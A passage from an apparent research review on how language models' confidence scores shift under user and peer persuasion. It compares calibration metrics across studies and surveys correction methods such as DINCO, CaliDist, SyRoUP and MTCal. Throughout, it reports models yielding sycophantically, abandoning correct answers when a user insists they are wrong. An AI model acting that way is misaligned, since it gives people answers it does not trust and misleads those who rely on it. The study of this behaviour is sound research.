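| Asks again | 5 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Agrees with the model | 8 | 2 | −0.10 |
| Says the model is wrong | 71 | 12 | −0.16 |
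| Gives a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Gives the right answer | 10 | 57 | −0.08 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives the right answer | 15 | 65 | −0.15 |

Tran concludes that the model responds to the answer in the reply, not to the user's stance. That fits the corrections, which were rare unless the reply contained the right answer. But the conclusion is too strong for harmful revisions, where the model abandons a right answer. Telling the model it was wrong, without offering another answer, overturned 60% of its right answers. Adding an accusation to a wrong answer reduced the losses of right answers from 77 to 30.

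The result for corrections held in the other models. In every full-size test that Tran kept, a challenge with the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. The models varied much more in how well they resisted wrong answers. On the same 200 questions, Phi-4 lost 8 right answers after a challenge with a wrong answer, while Llama-3-8B lost 56.

Errors that remained after one request to answer again were hard to correct. Qwen2.5-7B had 81 such errors. Asking three more times corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh conversation corrected none. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the right answers it had kept. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing. In preregistered replications on four models, including Qwen2.5-32B, every reply that did not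 supply the answer corrected less than 15% of such errors, the limit Tran had set in advance. However, when language models helped relabel the answers, one reply to Llama-3-8B reached 15%.

Tran also replaced the user's answer with a sentence retrieved from reference documents. When the sentence contained the right answer, the four models corrected 67% to 76% of the surviving errors. When it didn't, they corrected 2% to 12% and kept only 30% to 78% of their right answers. A peer who adds relevant-sounding text without the right answer may therefore do more harm than good.

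### How the four measures moved

The next table shows the average change in each measure for Qwen2.5-7B. In the last two rows, the user also says that the model is wrong.

| Reply | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
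| Gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

When the model was asked again, its stated confidence fell but likelihood rose, even though asking again adds no evidence and hardly changed which answers were right. A researcher who recorded only one of these measures could therefore report that the model had become less sure or more sure, depending on which one they chose.

Likelihood probably rose because the answer was already in the conversation, which makes the same words easier to predict. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how strongly the preceding text affects this score. They took answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and measured its likelihood after different prompts. The likelihood averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt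 that originally produced the answer.

The prompt also changed how well likelihood ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Its average AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. So stated confidence looks more reliable than likelihood after the bare question but less reliable after the original prompt, even though the answers are identical. Kim and Kang also found that a calibration fitted with one prompt didn't carry over to the other. They tested only single questions, but a peer's reply also changes the text before the answer, so a correction fitted to first answers may not work after an exchange.

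When the user's wrong answer replaced a right one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. Since P(True) can't exceed 1, it averaged at most 0.16 for the new answers, so the model was giving answers that it separately rated as very unlikely to be true. P(True) fell by only 0.17 on answers that stayed wrong and, as the overall average implies, by about 0.14 on right answers the model kept. In this test, a sharp fall in P(True) would have been a useful warning of a harmful revision, which neither stated confidence nor likelihood gave on average.

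### Why the fall in calibration error is not a repair

Tran then compared the measures with correctness before and after the user challenged the model and suggested a wrong answer, using the 195 questions for which the model stated a readable confidence both times.

| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
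| Sequence likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Before misleading persuasion, the model's stated confidence was far too low, averaging 0.28 when 59% of its answers were right. After persuasion it averaged 0.10, when 44% were right. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34, even though ECE improved for stated confidence and worsened only for token likelihood.

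ECE fell anyway because it adds the errors from overconfident and underconfident bins rather than letting them cancel. The averages imply that underconfident bins contributed about 0.40 before persuasion and 0.36 after, while overconfident bins contributed 0.09 and then 0.02. Overconfidence shrank because almost every number was near zero after persuasion.

In the extreme case, a model that always states 0% confidence has an ECE equal to its accuracy, so it scores better when it gets more answers wrong. With the accuracies in this test, its ECE would fall from 0.59 to 0.44. Nearly the same thing happened by accident in one of Tran's earlier output files, where the stated confidences had been divided by 100 one time too many. That pushed them all close to zero, and the ECE fell from 0.58 to 0.44.

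The rise in AUROC is a real improvement, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Stated confidence was close to useless for separating right from wrong answers before persuasion, but did so better than likelihood afterwards. P(True) matched likelihood before persuasion and performed best afterwards. These results come from one model, one dataset and one kind of reply, so they don't establish a general ranking of the measures.

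### Patterns and predictions that failed

The fall in stated confidence is mostly specific to Qwen2.5-7B. In all six of Tran's tests of that model, stated confidence fell after each of the four main replies. No other model whose stated confidence Tran could read reliably showed a fall after all four. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four, while Qwen2.5-3B's and Qwen2.5-14B's rose slightly when the user agreed. Tran set aside Llama-3-8B's stated values because most of them were zero.

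Other patterns were more consistent across models. Among four further models, all but Mistral-7B showed a higher likelihood after a request to answer again, and P(True) changed by at most 0.03.

Tran interprets the probe as tracking the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true, because the probe's reading rose even when the answer stayed wrong. This happened in all 24 combinations of model and dataset when Tran tested the probe on questions it had been trained on. On new questions, the rise was still clear in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but did not hold in the other four models tested.

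The results supported neither of Tran's original preregistered hypotheses. One predicted that stated confidence would rise under misleading persuasion while the probe's estimate would not. Stated confidence fell by 0.17 instead. The other predicted that, after persuasion, the probe would predict which answers were right better than stated confidence would. Its advantage was 0.06, with a confidence interval that included zero. Tran noticed the disagreement among the four measures only afterwards, so that comparison is exploratory. The later preregistered tests cover surviving errors and retrieval, and don't confirm the disagreement.

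### A second experiment with the opposite result

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed P(Sufficient), ran a similar comparison on three open models. In their tests, a user replied to the model's answer with one of eight messages, such as "Are you certain about that?" or an appeal to what most people think. The table gives ECE in percent before and after that reply. SciQ contains science exam questions, and Natural Questions real search queries.

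| Model | Dataset | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 22 → 42 | 6 → 26 | 23 → 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SciQ | 15 → 32 | 7 → 22 | 18 → 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 42 → 51 | 24 → 35 | 33 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 44 → 58 | 24 → 33 | 31 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciQ | 20 → 35 | 12 → 24 | 18 → 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 34 → 46 | 34 → 50 | 41 → 56 |
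| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 26 → 31 | 10 → 15 | 26 → 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SciQ | 15 → 20 | 15 → 21 | 15 → 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 48 → 47 | 22 → 26 | 44 → 44 |

Calibration worsened in 25 of the 27 comparisons. The two exceptions, both for Gemma 2 on Natural Questions, improved by less than a point. On average, ECE rose by 10.7 points for stated confidence, 10.8 for likelihood, and 6.3 for P(True). Persuasion therefore worsened calibration about as much for likelihood as for stated confidence. Likelihood was better calibrated than stated confidence beforehand, though, and still was afterwards in seven of the nine rows.

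A rise in likelihood also did not mean that the answer had improved. With Llama-3.1-8B, the answer changed from right to wrong in 23.7% of the conversations in which likelihood rose.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the ECE of likelihood rose in both papers, from 0.23 to 0.41 in one and from 0.24 to 0.33 in the other. Their figures for stated confidence moved in opposite directions, falling from 50% to 38% in Tran's paper and rising from 44% to 58% in the paper by Zhang and colleagues.

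### What could explain the contradiction

The most likely explanation is that the same model stated low confidence in one experiment and high confidence in the other. Persuasion lowers accuracy in both cases, which narrows the gap between stated confidence and accuracy if confidence is below accuracy and widens it if confidence is above. For example, a model that always stated 95% would see its ECE rise from 44% to 58% if its accuracy fell from 51% to 37%, which is about the same loss of accuracy as in Tran's test.

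Other evidence suggests that Tran's numbers are unusually low. Zhang and colleagues used the method from *Just Ask for Calibration*, which asks for the probability that an answer is correct. Kim and Kang used a prompt from the same paper and found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy in all 15 model-dataset combinations in one analysis, including Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. Tran instead reads the number from a separate confidence field in the model's reply, which may partly explain the average of 0.28.

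The replies also differed. Tran's user always gave a wrong answer, while only one of the eight messages in Zhang and colleagues' experiment contained any answer. In Tran's data, accuracy fell to 30% after a challenge without an answer, compared with 44% after a challenge with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' messages may therefore have reduced accuracy more, which would further raise the ECE of an overconfident model.

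The difference in scoring probably matters less. Tran counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, while Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge each answer. When Kim and Kang replaced a containment rule with exact matching, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average. A difference of that size could change the ECE, but it couldn't turn Tran's underconfident model into an overconfident one, because accuracy would have to fall from 59% to below 28%. Zhang and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, while Tran always took the most probable token, but this difference is unlikely to reverse the result.

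A direct test would give the model both confidence prompts in the same dialogues and report average confidence and accuracy alongside expected calibration error (ECE). Until someone runs that test, neither figure shows how persuasion affects stated confidence in general. Neither paper tested a frontier model.

### Stated confidence as commitment

Stated confidence follows correctness only loosely, and two papers from 2026 suggest that it reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4o and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated token probability in the first round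 had been 77%.

In all four models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probability did. But adding it to token probability improved predictions of when each model would abstain. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so they carried partly different information.

Kumaran then tested directly whether stated confidence predicts the decision better than it predicts the truth. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would follow. A later prompt showed it the answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know." Kumaran measured the difference between two AUROCs on the same questions:

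gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

On average across all the tests, stated confidence separated kept answers from withheld ones better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. The average gap in AUROC was 0.16, equivalent to, for example, 0.78 for kept versus withheld and 0.62 for right versus wrong. For token probability, the gap was close to zero. The result extends to larger reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, where stated confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

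A positive gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict the decision perfectly, even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict and tested the remainder in the four models without extended reasoning. The remainder predicted the later decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. If it were extra evidence about the answer, it should have helped to identify right answers too. Removing the part of token probability that stated confidence could predict left a remainder that predicted both the decision (AUROC 0.63) and correctness (0.69).

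Internal activations in Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. A probe on activations from just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A second probe predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activations in a direction specific to low stated confidence also made the model abstain more often.

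One weakness is that the confidence rating and the later decision both come from prompts that show the model its earlier answer, while the token probability comes from a prompt that doesn't. The probes also read activations from a prompt that contains the answer. As the first section described, models are more confident in answers presented as their own, so part of the link between rating and decision may come from how a model reacts to seeing its own answer again. Repeating the test with the answer attributed to another model would show how much of the link comes from this reaction.

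Neither paper included a peer, so the commitment account is still untested for models that see another agent's view. If the account is correct, a model in the opening example that switches from B to A and is ready to defend A should state high confidence in A, whether or not the peer was right.

Tran's results only partly fit the account. Commitment could explain why stated confidence ranked answers better after persuasion. The model had switched 30 right answers to wrong ones, and if it was less committed to these wrong answers than to the right answers it had defended, they would fall to the bottom of the ranking. That alone could raise the AUROC from 0.56 to about 0.68, compared with the observed 0.73. But commitment can't easily explain why stated confidence fell by 0.10 when the user agreed with the model, since the model kept nearly all its right answers in that case.

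### Whether different questions about confidence measure the same thing

The commitment account also requires a model's rating to be stable enough to reflect some internal state. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each answering alone. They asked for confidence on factual and mathematical questions in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero.

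Before the experiment, the researchers decided to call the formats consistent if their rank correlation was at least 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice to answer or pass, and −0.07 between the number and the choice. Under the scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, but the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

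This result is hard to explain under the commitment account, because stated confidence should predict decisions such as whether to answer. One reason may be that the Qwen2.5 models were much smaller than Kumaran's, which had at least 27 billion parameters where the size is known. Another possible reason is that the Qwen2.5 models gave almost every answer a confidence near 100, which leaves little variation for predicting their decisions.

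*I-CALM* (2026) reports a counterexample from a commercial model, GPT-4o mini. The model's stated confidence and token probability had a correlation of about 0.54 on factual questions, and changing the confidence format made little difference to its calibration. The two findings aren't directly opposed, since overall calibration can stay the same while the ratings of individual questions change. But the weak correlations in small Qwen models may not hold for stronger models.

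Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a hidden-state probe and with agreement among ten sampled answers, after calibrating the measures. On the 842 questions with all three, stated confidence had the lowest ECE, at 0.03 compared with 0.07 for sampled answers, largely because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, much like the constant forecaster in the first section. Agreement among samples had about twice the resolution, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It also had a better Brier score than stated confidence, 0.147 compared with 0.171, but required about ten times as much computation.

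The data didn't support the researchers' hypothesis that disagreements between stated confidence and the other measures would fall into distinct types. They had expected these types to depend on features such as question length or the presence of digits, and to recur across models and tasks. Excessive caution initially seemed ten times as common as unfounded certainty, but this was mainly because calibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded the 0.5 cut-off. When the researchers used the size of the disagreement instead, it averaged almost zero, and none of the question features predicted it.

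The data contradicted two of their other four preregistered hypotheses: that the three formats would agree, and that the measures would differ clearly in ECE. The data partly supported a third, about how early in the network the probe becomes informative. The researchers couldn't test the fourth, a comparison of the 7-billion-parameter model before and after instruction training, because the version without instruction training used essentially only two of the five confidence labels.

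## Asking for confidence in ways that resist suggestion

A developer who can't retrain a model can still choose when to ask for its confidence, how to present the answer it rates, and how to adjust the number afterwards. Researchers tested most of these methods on models answering alone, so for several we can only infer how well they would work after a model has read a peer's answer.

### Recording confidence before exposure

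The simplest method is to ask for an answer and a confidence score before the model sees anyone else's view, and to store both outside the conversation, where nothing a peer writes later can change them. Suppose a system stores "B, 80%" in the opening example. The model then reads that a peer with 70% accuracy chose A, and it switches to A with 90% confidence. Under Bayes' rule, B should still have 63%, so the model overreacted. We couldn't tell this from the later score alone.

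But a system that relies only on the stored number ignores any real evidence the peer has. If the peer is right 95% of the time, confidence in B should fall to 17%, and a system that kept B would be wrong in about five out of six such cases. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate this correction only because we know the peer's accuracy. When a peer supplies a document or a calculation, the system also needs the model's second judgement, which is a reason to keep both numbers.

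Each stored confidence score also has to be recorded with the answer it refers to, because the agent may then give a different one. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examined groups in which agents report their confidence and the most confident one speaks next. In 20.4% of cases in the main test, the answer an agent gave when it spoke differed from the one it had just reported. The scores were also too high, even though they were collected before the agent spoke. They averaged 79%, while 52% of the answers were right.

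A correction fitted to answers that models give alone may fail once they see other agents' answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested a method that returns a set of answers meant to contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. The guarantee was based on answers the models gave alone. After the models read other agents' answers, the sets for low-confidence questions contained the right answer 47% of the time instead of 87%. The average over all questions was still 76%, so someone monitoring only the average could miss the failure.

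Recording confidence early takes at most one extra query per model. Asking in a copy of the conversation, as suggested earlier for monitoring, should keep the request from weakening the model. It also keeps the score out of the model's context, which matters because a model's confidence can drift in response to its own earlier output. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* distinguishes this drift from sycophancy. Qu and colleagues also recorded ratings before exposure, but used them to measure change rather than to choose answers.

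### Presenting the answer as someone else's

Models are more confident in an answer they appear to have written, so another method is to present the answer as someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on MMLU exam questions. They placed each of the four answer options, one at a time, either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. They measured the model's confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high".

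The table shows how much more confident models were when the answer appeared to be their own. The last two columns give the open models' average Brier score.

| Measure | Extra confidence, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 | Brier score, model's own answer | Brier score, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points | 0.55 | 0.35 |
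| Label | 26.8 points | 22.2 points | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Sycophancy would predict the opposite, since a model that wanted to please the user should rate the user's answer higher.

The improvement in Brier score was easy to achieve, because three quarters of the options are wrong by design and almost anything that lowers confidence will help. Stating 25% for every option would score 0.19, and only the labels did better. The ratings also remained incoherent. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but it averaged between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the model supplied it.

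The effect also appeared with answers the researchers had not forced on the model. On school maths problems, where the model rated a single answer, it was 10 to 20 points more confident when the answer appeared to be its own, and its ECE was 8 to 14 points higher. The researchers did not report AUROC, so we don't know whether the method helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

The models were tested without peers. In a discussion, hiding who wrote an answer could do harm, since Gemma 3 12B changed its answer more than twice as often when it couldn't see that the answer was its own. A developer could avoid this by changing the attribution only in a separate rating prompt, which takes one query. That prompt could also include the peer's answer, with neither answer presented as the model's own, but this is untested.

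### Rating the alternatives as well

A high confidence rating means little if the model would rate a contradictory answer just as highly. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (ICLR 2026), Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that reports 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confidence that he was born in 1990. They use the term *suggestibility* for a model's tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt. Their method, DINCO, measures suggestibility and corrects for it.

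The model first answers the question and generates several alternative answers. It then rates each one in a separate prompt, so it can't make the ratings add up to 100% by simple arithmetic. Suppose it gives three incompatible answers ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. DINCO divides the first rating by the total:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.375

If the total is below 1, the rating stays as it is, because the model may simply not have generated the right answer.

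Some alternatives may overlap, so the full method gives each one two weights, both computed using a small language model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. One weight is lower when other alternatives say the same thing. If the second and third answers above were rewordings of each other, each would count half, the total would be 1.65, and the first answer would get 0.9/1.65 = 0.55. The other weight is lower when an alternative doesn't contradict the main answer. If the third answer only restated the first, its weight would be zero, and the first would get 0.9/1.7 = 0.53.

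DINCO then averages this result with the share of sampled answers that match the main one. In the example, if four of six answers match, counting the main answer itself, the final confidence is (0.67 + 0.375)/2 = 0.52. Wang and Stengel-Eskin added the share of matching answers because the answer a model is most likely to generate is often not the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, the two answers were the same on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

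When asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* keeps in her cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" and gave it a P(True) of 1.00, but it gave the same score to a bomb and to a stash of drugs. Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 reduced the normalized confidence in "A gun" to 0.17, even though that answer was close to the reference answer, "A machine gun".

### Evidence for suggestibility and results for DINCO

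Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested whether models are more suggestible when they have less knowledge. They had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then added up the ratings for each question. The mean and median totals were higher on questions the model got wrong than on questions it got right. If its confidence had matched its accuracy, the totals should have been near 0 on the questions it got wrong and near 1 on the others. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on harder factual questions.

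This supports the hypothesis, although a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacks the knowledge. Every rated claim also appeared in the prompt, so the test can't separate the effect of seeing a claim from a general tendency to rate plausible answers highly.

The next table compares DINCO with stated confidence and with agreement among ten sampled answers. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC. For the two commercial models, the researchers used only text output and took the stated confidence from a reply that lists ten guesses with a probability for each.

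| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | 0.364 / 0.697 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.170 / 0.825 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.310 / 0.791 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.117 / 0.857 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.226 / 0.773 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.037 / 0.857 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.311 / 0.731 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.101 / 0.791 |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.161 / 0.605 |
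| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.535 / 0.566 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.079 / 0.697 |

DINCO had the lowest ECE in every row. It also ranked answers best for the four open models, but agreement among samples ranked them better for the two commercial models. Access to token probabilities raised DINCO's AUROC to 0.786 for GPT-4.1 and 0.762 for Gemini. A developer who sees only text output and must decide which answers to trust may therefore do better with agreement among samples.

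DINCO needs five extra samples and five alternatives per question, plus a rating for each alternative. On Qwen3-8B, this took 32% more computation than drawing ten samples, or 10% more when the model generated and rated each alternative in a single conversation. Even drawing 100 samples didn't match DINCO's calibration.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested models without peers. Peer pressure could violate DINCO's main assumption, that suggestibility inflates all competing answers by the same factor, because a peer who endorses one answer inflates that answer in particular. If a peer backed the second answer and the ratings changed from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.6, 0.95 and 0.7, DINCO would give the first answer 0.27 and the second 0.42. Normalizing would preserve the peer's influence, even if the peer knew nothing. Running DINCO before the model sees the peer's answer would avoid this, but the result,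 like any first-round score, would omit the peer's evidence.

### Using false suggestions as a test

A system can also apply pressure deliberately and see whether the answer survives. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, first have a model choose a label for a text and record its confidence. For each label the model didn't choose, a new prompt then adds a claim in its favour, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by that label. Their score combines two quantities:

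reliability = (1 − μ) / δ

Here μ is the average confidence the model gives to answers it switches to, counting zero when it doesn't switch. δ is the gap between its initial confidence and its average confidence under suggestion. A curve fitted on 200 labelled examples converts the reliability into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the initial confidence.

With token probabilities, average ECE fell from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 26.3% to 3.8% for Qwen3 8B. With stated confidence, it fell from 18.0% to 10.0% for Llama and from 14.8% to 7.0% for Qwen3. But the same kind of suggestion slightly raised ECE for the stated confidence of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

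Some of the gain comes from the labelled examples, which let any method correct general overconfidence. The AUROC results are better evidence that the suggestions add information, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which a single rescaling curve can't change. Qwen3 8B's average AUROC across four datasets rose from 0.62 to 0.70.

The formula is flawed because δ measures the change in confidence in whichever answer the model holds at the time. A model that switches from B at 80% to A at 80% has a δ of zero. Since the formula divides by δ plus a tiny constant, this model counts as far more reliable than one that keeps B and drops to 70%. A δ of zero is likely when models state round numbers, which may partly explain the weaker results for stated confidence.

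CaliDist needs one extra query per alternative label, so a ten-label task needs nine. It tests how a model responds to misleading claims, but not in an exchange with other agents. A model that abandons correct answers whenever it reads a contrary claim would also lose confidence in answers it knows.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, instead have the model imagine the opposite suggestion before it answers. Using a prompt with ten worked examples, they ask the model what the user suggests, what it would answer if the user suggested the reverse, and what it would answer if it ignored the user. They scored six models on how much more often each said "yes" to contested questions when nudged towards "yes" than when nudged away from it. A score of 0 means the nudge had no effect, and 1 means the model said "yes" ten times as often. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's score for confident suggestions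 fell from 1.40 to 0.02.

Telling models not to be sycophantic was less reliable and made some models more sycophantic. But the imagined reversal pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to go against the user, further in that direction. The reversal requires a longer prompt and reply but no extra query. The test questions had no right answer, so it's unclear whether the same steps would improve confidence scores.

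### Correcting for what the speaker said

A model's explanation rarely reveals that a suggestion influenced it. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, gave a model a wrong suggestion in half of the prompts they checked, but only 1.5% of its explanations mentioned relying on the user. They proposed SyRoUP, an early correction that takes the suggestion into account. It extends a standard method called Platt scaling, which turns a raw confidence signal Z into a probability p:

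ln(p / (1 − p)) = αZ + β

Platt scaling fits one α and one β to labelled examples. SyRoUP in effect fits a separate pair for each of four situations: no suggestion, a suggestion without stated confidence, one from a user who is "about 20% sure", and one from a user who is "about 80% sure".

SyRoUP does not take the suggested answer as an input, which limits the correction. A reliable speaker should raise the model's confidence by agreeing and lower it by disagreeing, but SyRoUP treats both cases alike unless the model's own signal has already changed.

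Sicilia and colleagues tested it with simulated users, on models that predicted how conversations would end, such as whether a negotiation would reach a deal. In one version, the users' confidence was informative, because they were right 20% of the time when 20% sure and 80% of the time when 80% sure. In the other, they were right half the time, however sure they said they were. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each method explained, on a scale where always stating the average accuracy would score zero.

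| Signal | Method | Informative users | Uninformative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Platt scaling | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Stated confidence | SyRoUP | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Token probability | Platt scaling | −0.6% | −0.1% |
| Token probability | SyRoUP | 5.0% | 0.2% |

SyRoUP needs informative speakers because it can learn only from differences between the categories. Models tend to follow suggestions, so they're right more often after hearing from someone who is 80% sure, if such people are usually right. If speakers' confidence doesn't track their accuracy, the extra parameters fit mostly noise. This would be a problem with model peers such as GPT-4o, whose stated confidence was nearly as high on wrong answers as on right ones. SyRoUP requires no extra queries when the speaker states a confidence, but it needs labelled examples of each situation.

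Two of its authors later worked on BASIL, which starts from a prior the model gives before it sees any opinion. Atwell and colleagues first calibrate that prior against known outcomes. They then multiply the odds of the model's later estimate by the same factor that calibration applied to the prior's odds. Suppose a model's prior of 0.80 should have been 0.70. Calibration lowers its odds from 4 to 2.33, a factor of 0.58. If the model moves to 0.90 after reading evidence, the corrected estimate is 0.84.

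This correction can't remove sycophancy. If the model's stated confidence were 0.95 after it also saw the user's opinion, the correction would lower it to 0.92. But the correction applies the same factor to the estimates with and without the user's opinion, so the gap between them stays at 0.75 in log-odds.

The researchers compared the effect of attributing a belief to the user with that of attributing the same belief to a third party. In Llama 3.2 3B, attributing it to the user moved the estimate by an extra 0.62 in log-odds before correction and 0.61 after. The extra shift was only 0.08 in GPT-4o mini and 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5, and the correction did not change either.

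BASIL's comparison is still useful for detecting sycophancy because it separates the effect of a claim from the effect of the person making it. Checking one estimate against Bayes' rule takes four probability questions, and each additional speaker adds one more. The researchers tested the comparison with stated opinions from users and third parties, but not in discussions between models.

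## Training and combining confidence in groups of models

Developers who have labelled conversations can train a correction for a model's confidence instead of relying on prompts. They can also let models use each other's confidence scores, or use the combined scores to decide whether a person should check the group's answer. Most of these methods learn from example conversations, so they may fail when later conversations put a different kind of pressure on the model.

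### Correcting confidence at each turn

Zhang and colleagues found that their eight persuasive messages worsened the calibration of almost every signal they tested. They also trained a correction called MTCal, a small neural network that reads the language model's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the conversation, and outputs a confidence score. MTCal doesn't change the language model.

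To train the network, the researchers run conversations about 800 questions with known answers. They sort the answers from each turn into bins by sequence likelihood. The share of right answers in each bin becomes the target for every answer in it. Suppose 40 second-turn answers have a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9, and 18 of them are right. The network then learns to output 0.45 for all 40. First-turn answers with the same likelihood might have a target of 0.80, so the network learns how often answers with a given likelihood are right at each turn.

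The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA after one persuasive message. For the middle column, the researchers measured the likelihood of the second-turn answer given only the original question.

| Model | Likelihood, whole conversation | Likelihood, original question only | MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4% | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4% | 24.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.5% | 10.3% | 9.2% |

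For Llama, deleting the conversation gives about three quarters of MTCal's improvement without any training. For Gemma, the paper reports MTCal's error as 9.2% in one place and 10.2% in another, so MTCal's network may add almost nothing. The network clearly helps only Qwen, whose likelihood was already badly calibrated when it answered alone.

MTCal improves calibration much more than it improves the ranking of answers. Over all of Llama's TriviaQA conversations, MTCal's Brier score was 0.200, compared with 0.222 for likelihood. The smaller improvement in ranking is unsurprising because the training targets are the same for right and wrong answers in a bin. The targets also depend only on the likelihood and the turn, so a lookup table could reproduce them. Comparing MTCal with such a table would show whether the hidden states add anything.

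Zhang and colleagues also trained MTCal on TriviaQA and tested it on science questions and search queries, where it worked nearly as well. But the persuasive messages came from the same set of eight, so the test doesn't show whether MTCal works under new kinds of pressure. All eight messages challenge the model. In the dialogues that Tran recorded, likelihood rose much more when the user agreed than when the user gave a wrong answer, so a correction learned from challenges could be wrong after agreement. It could also be wrong when a peer supplies the right answer, which is also untested, because the network may have learned that changed answers are usually wrong. A simple first check would be to train MTCal without one type of message and then test it on that type.

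### Using the score while the model writes

ConfChat, from the same paper, uses MTCal's score to choose the words of an answer. At each step, it takes the five most probable next tokens and gives each a score:

token score = 0.4 × probability + 0.6 × MTCal confidence

After the user replies, ConfChat also scores the tokens the model would have chosen in response to the original question. If a token is on both lists, ConfChat adds its two scores. The model then writes the token with the highest total.

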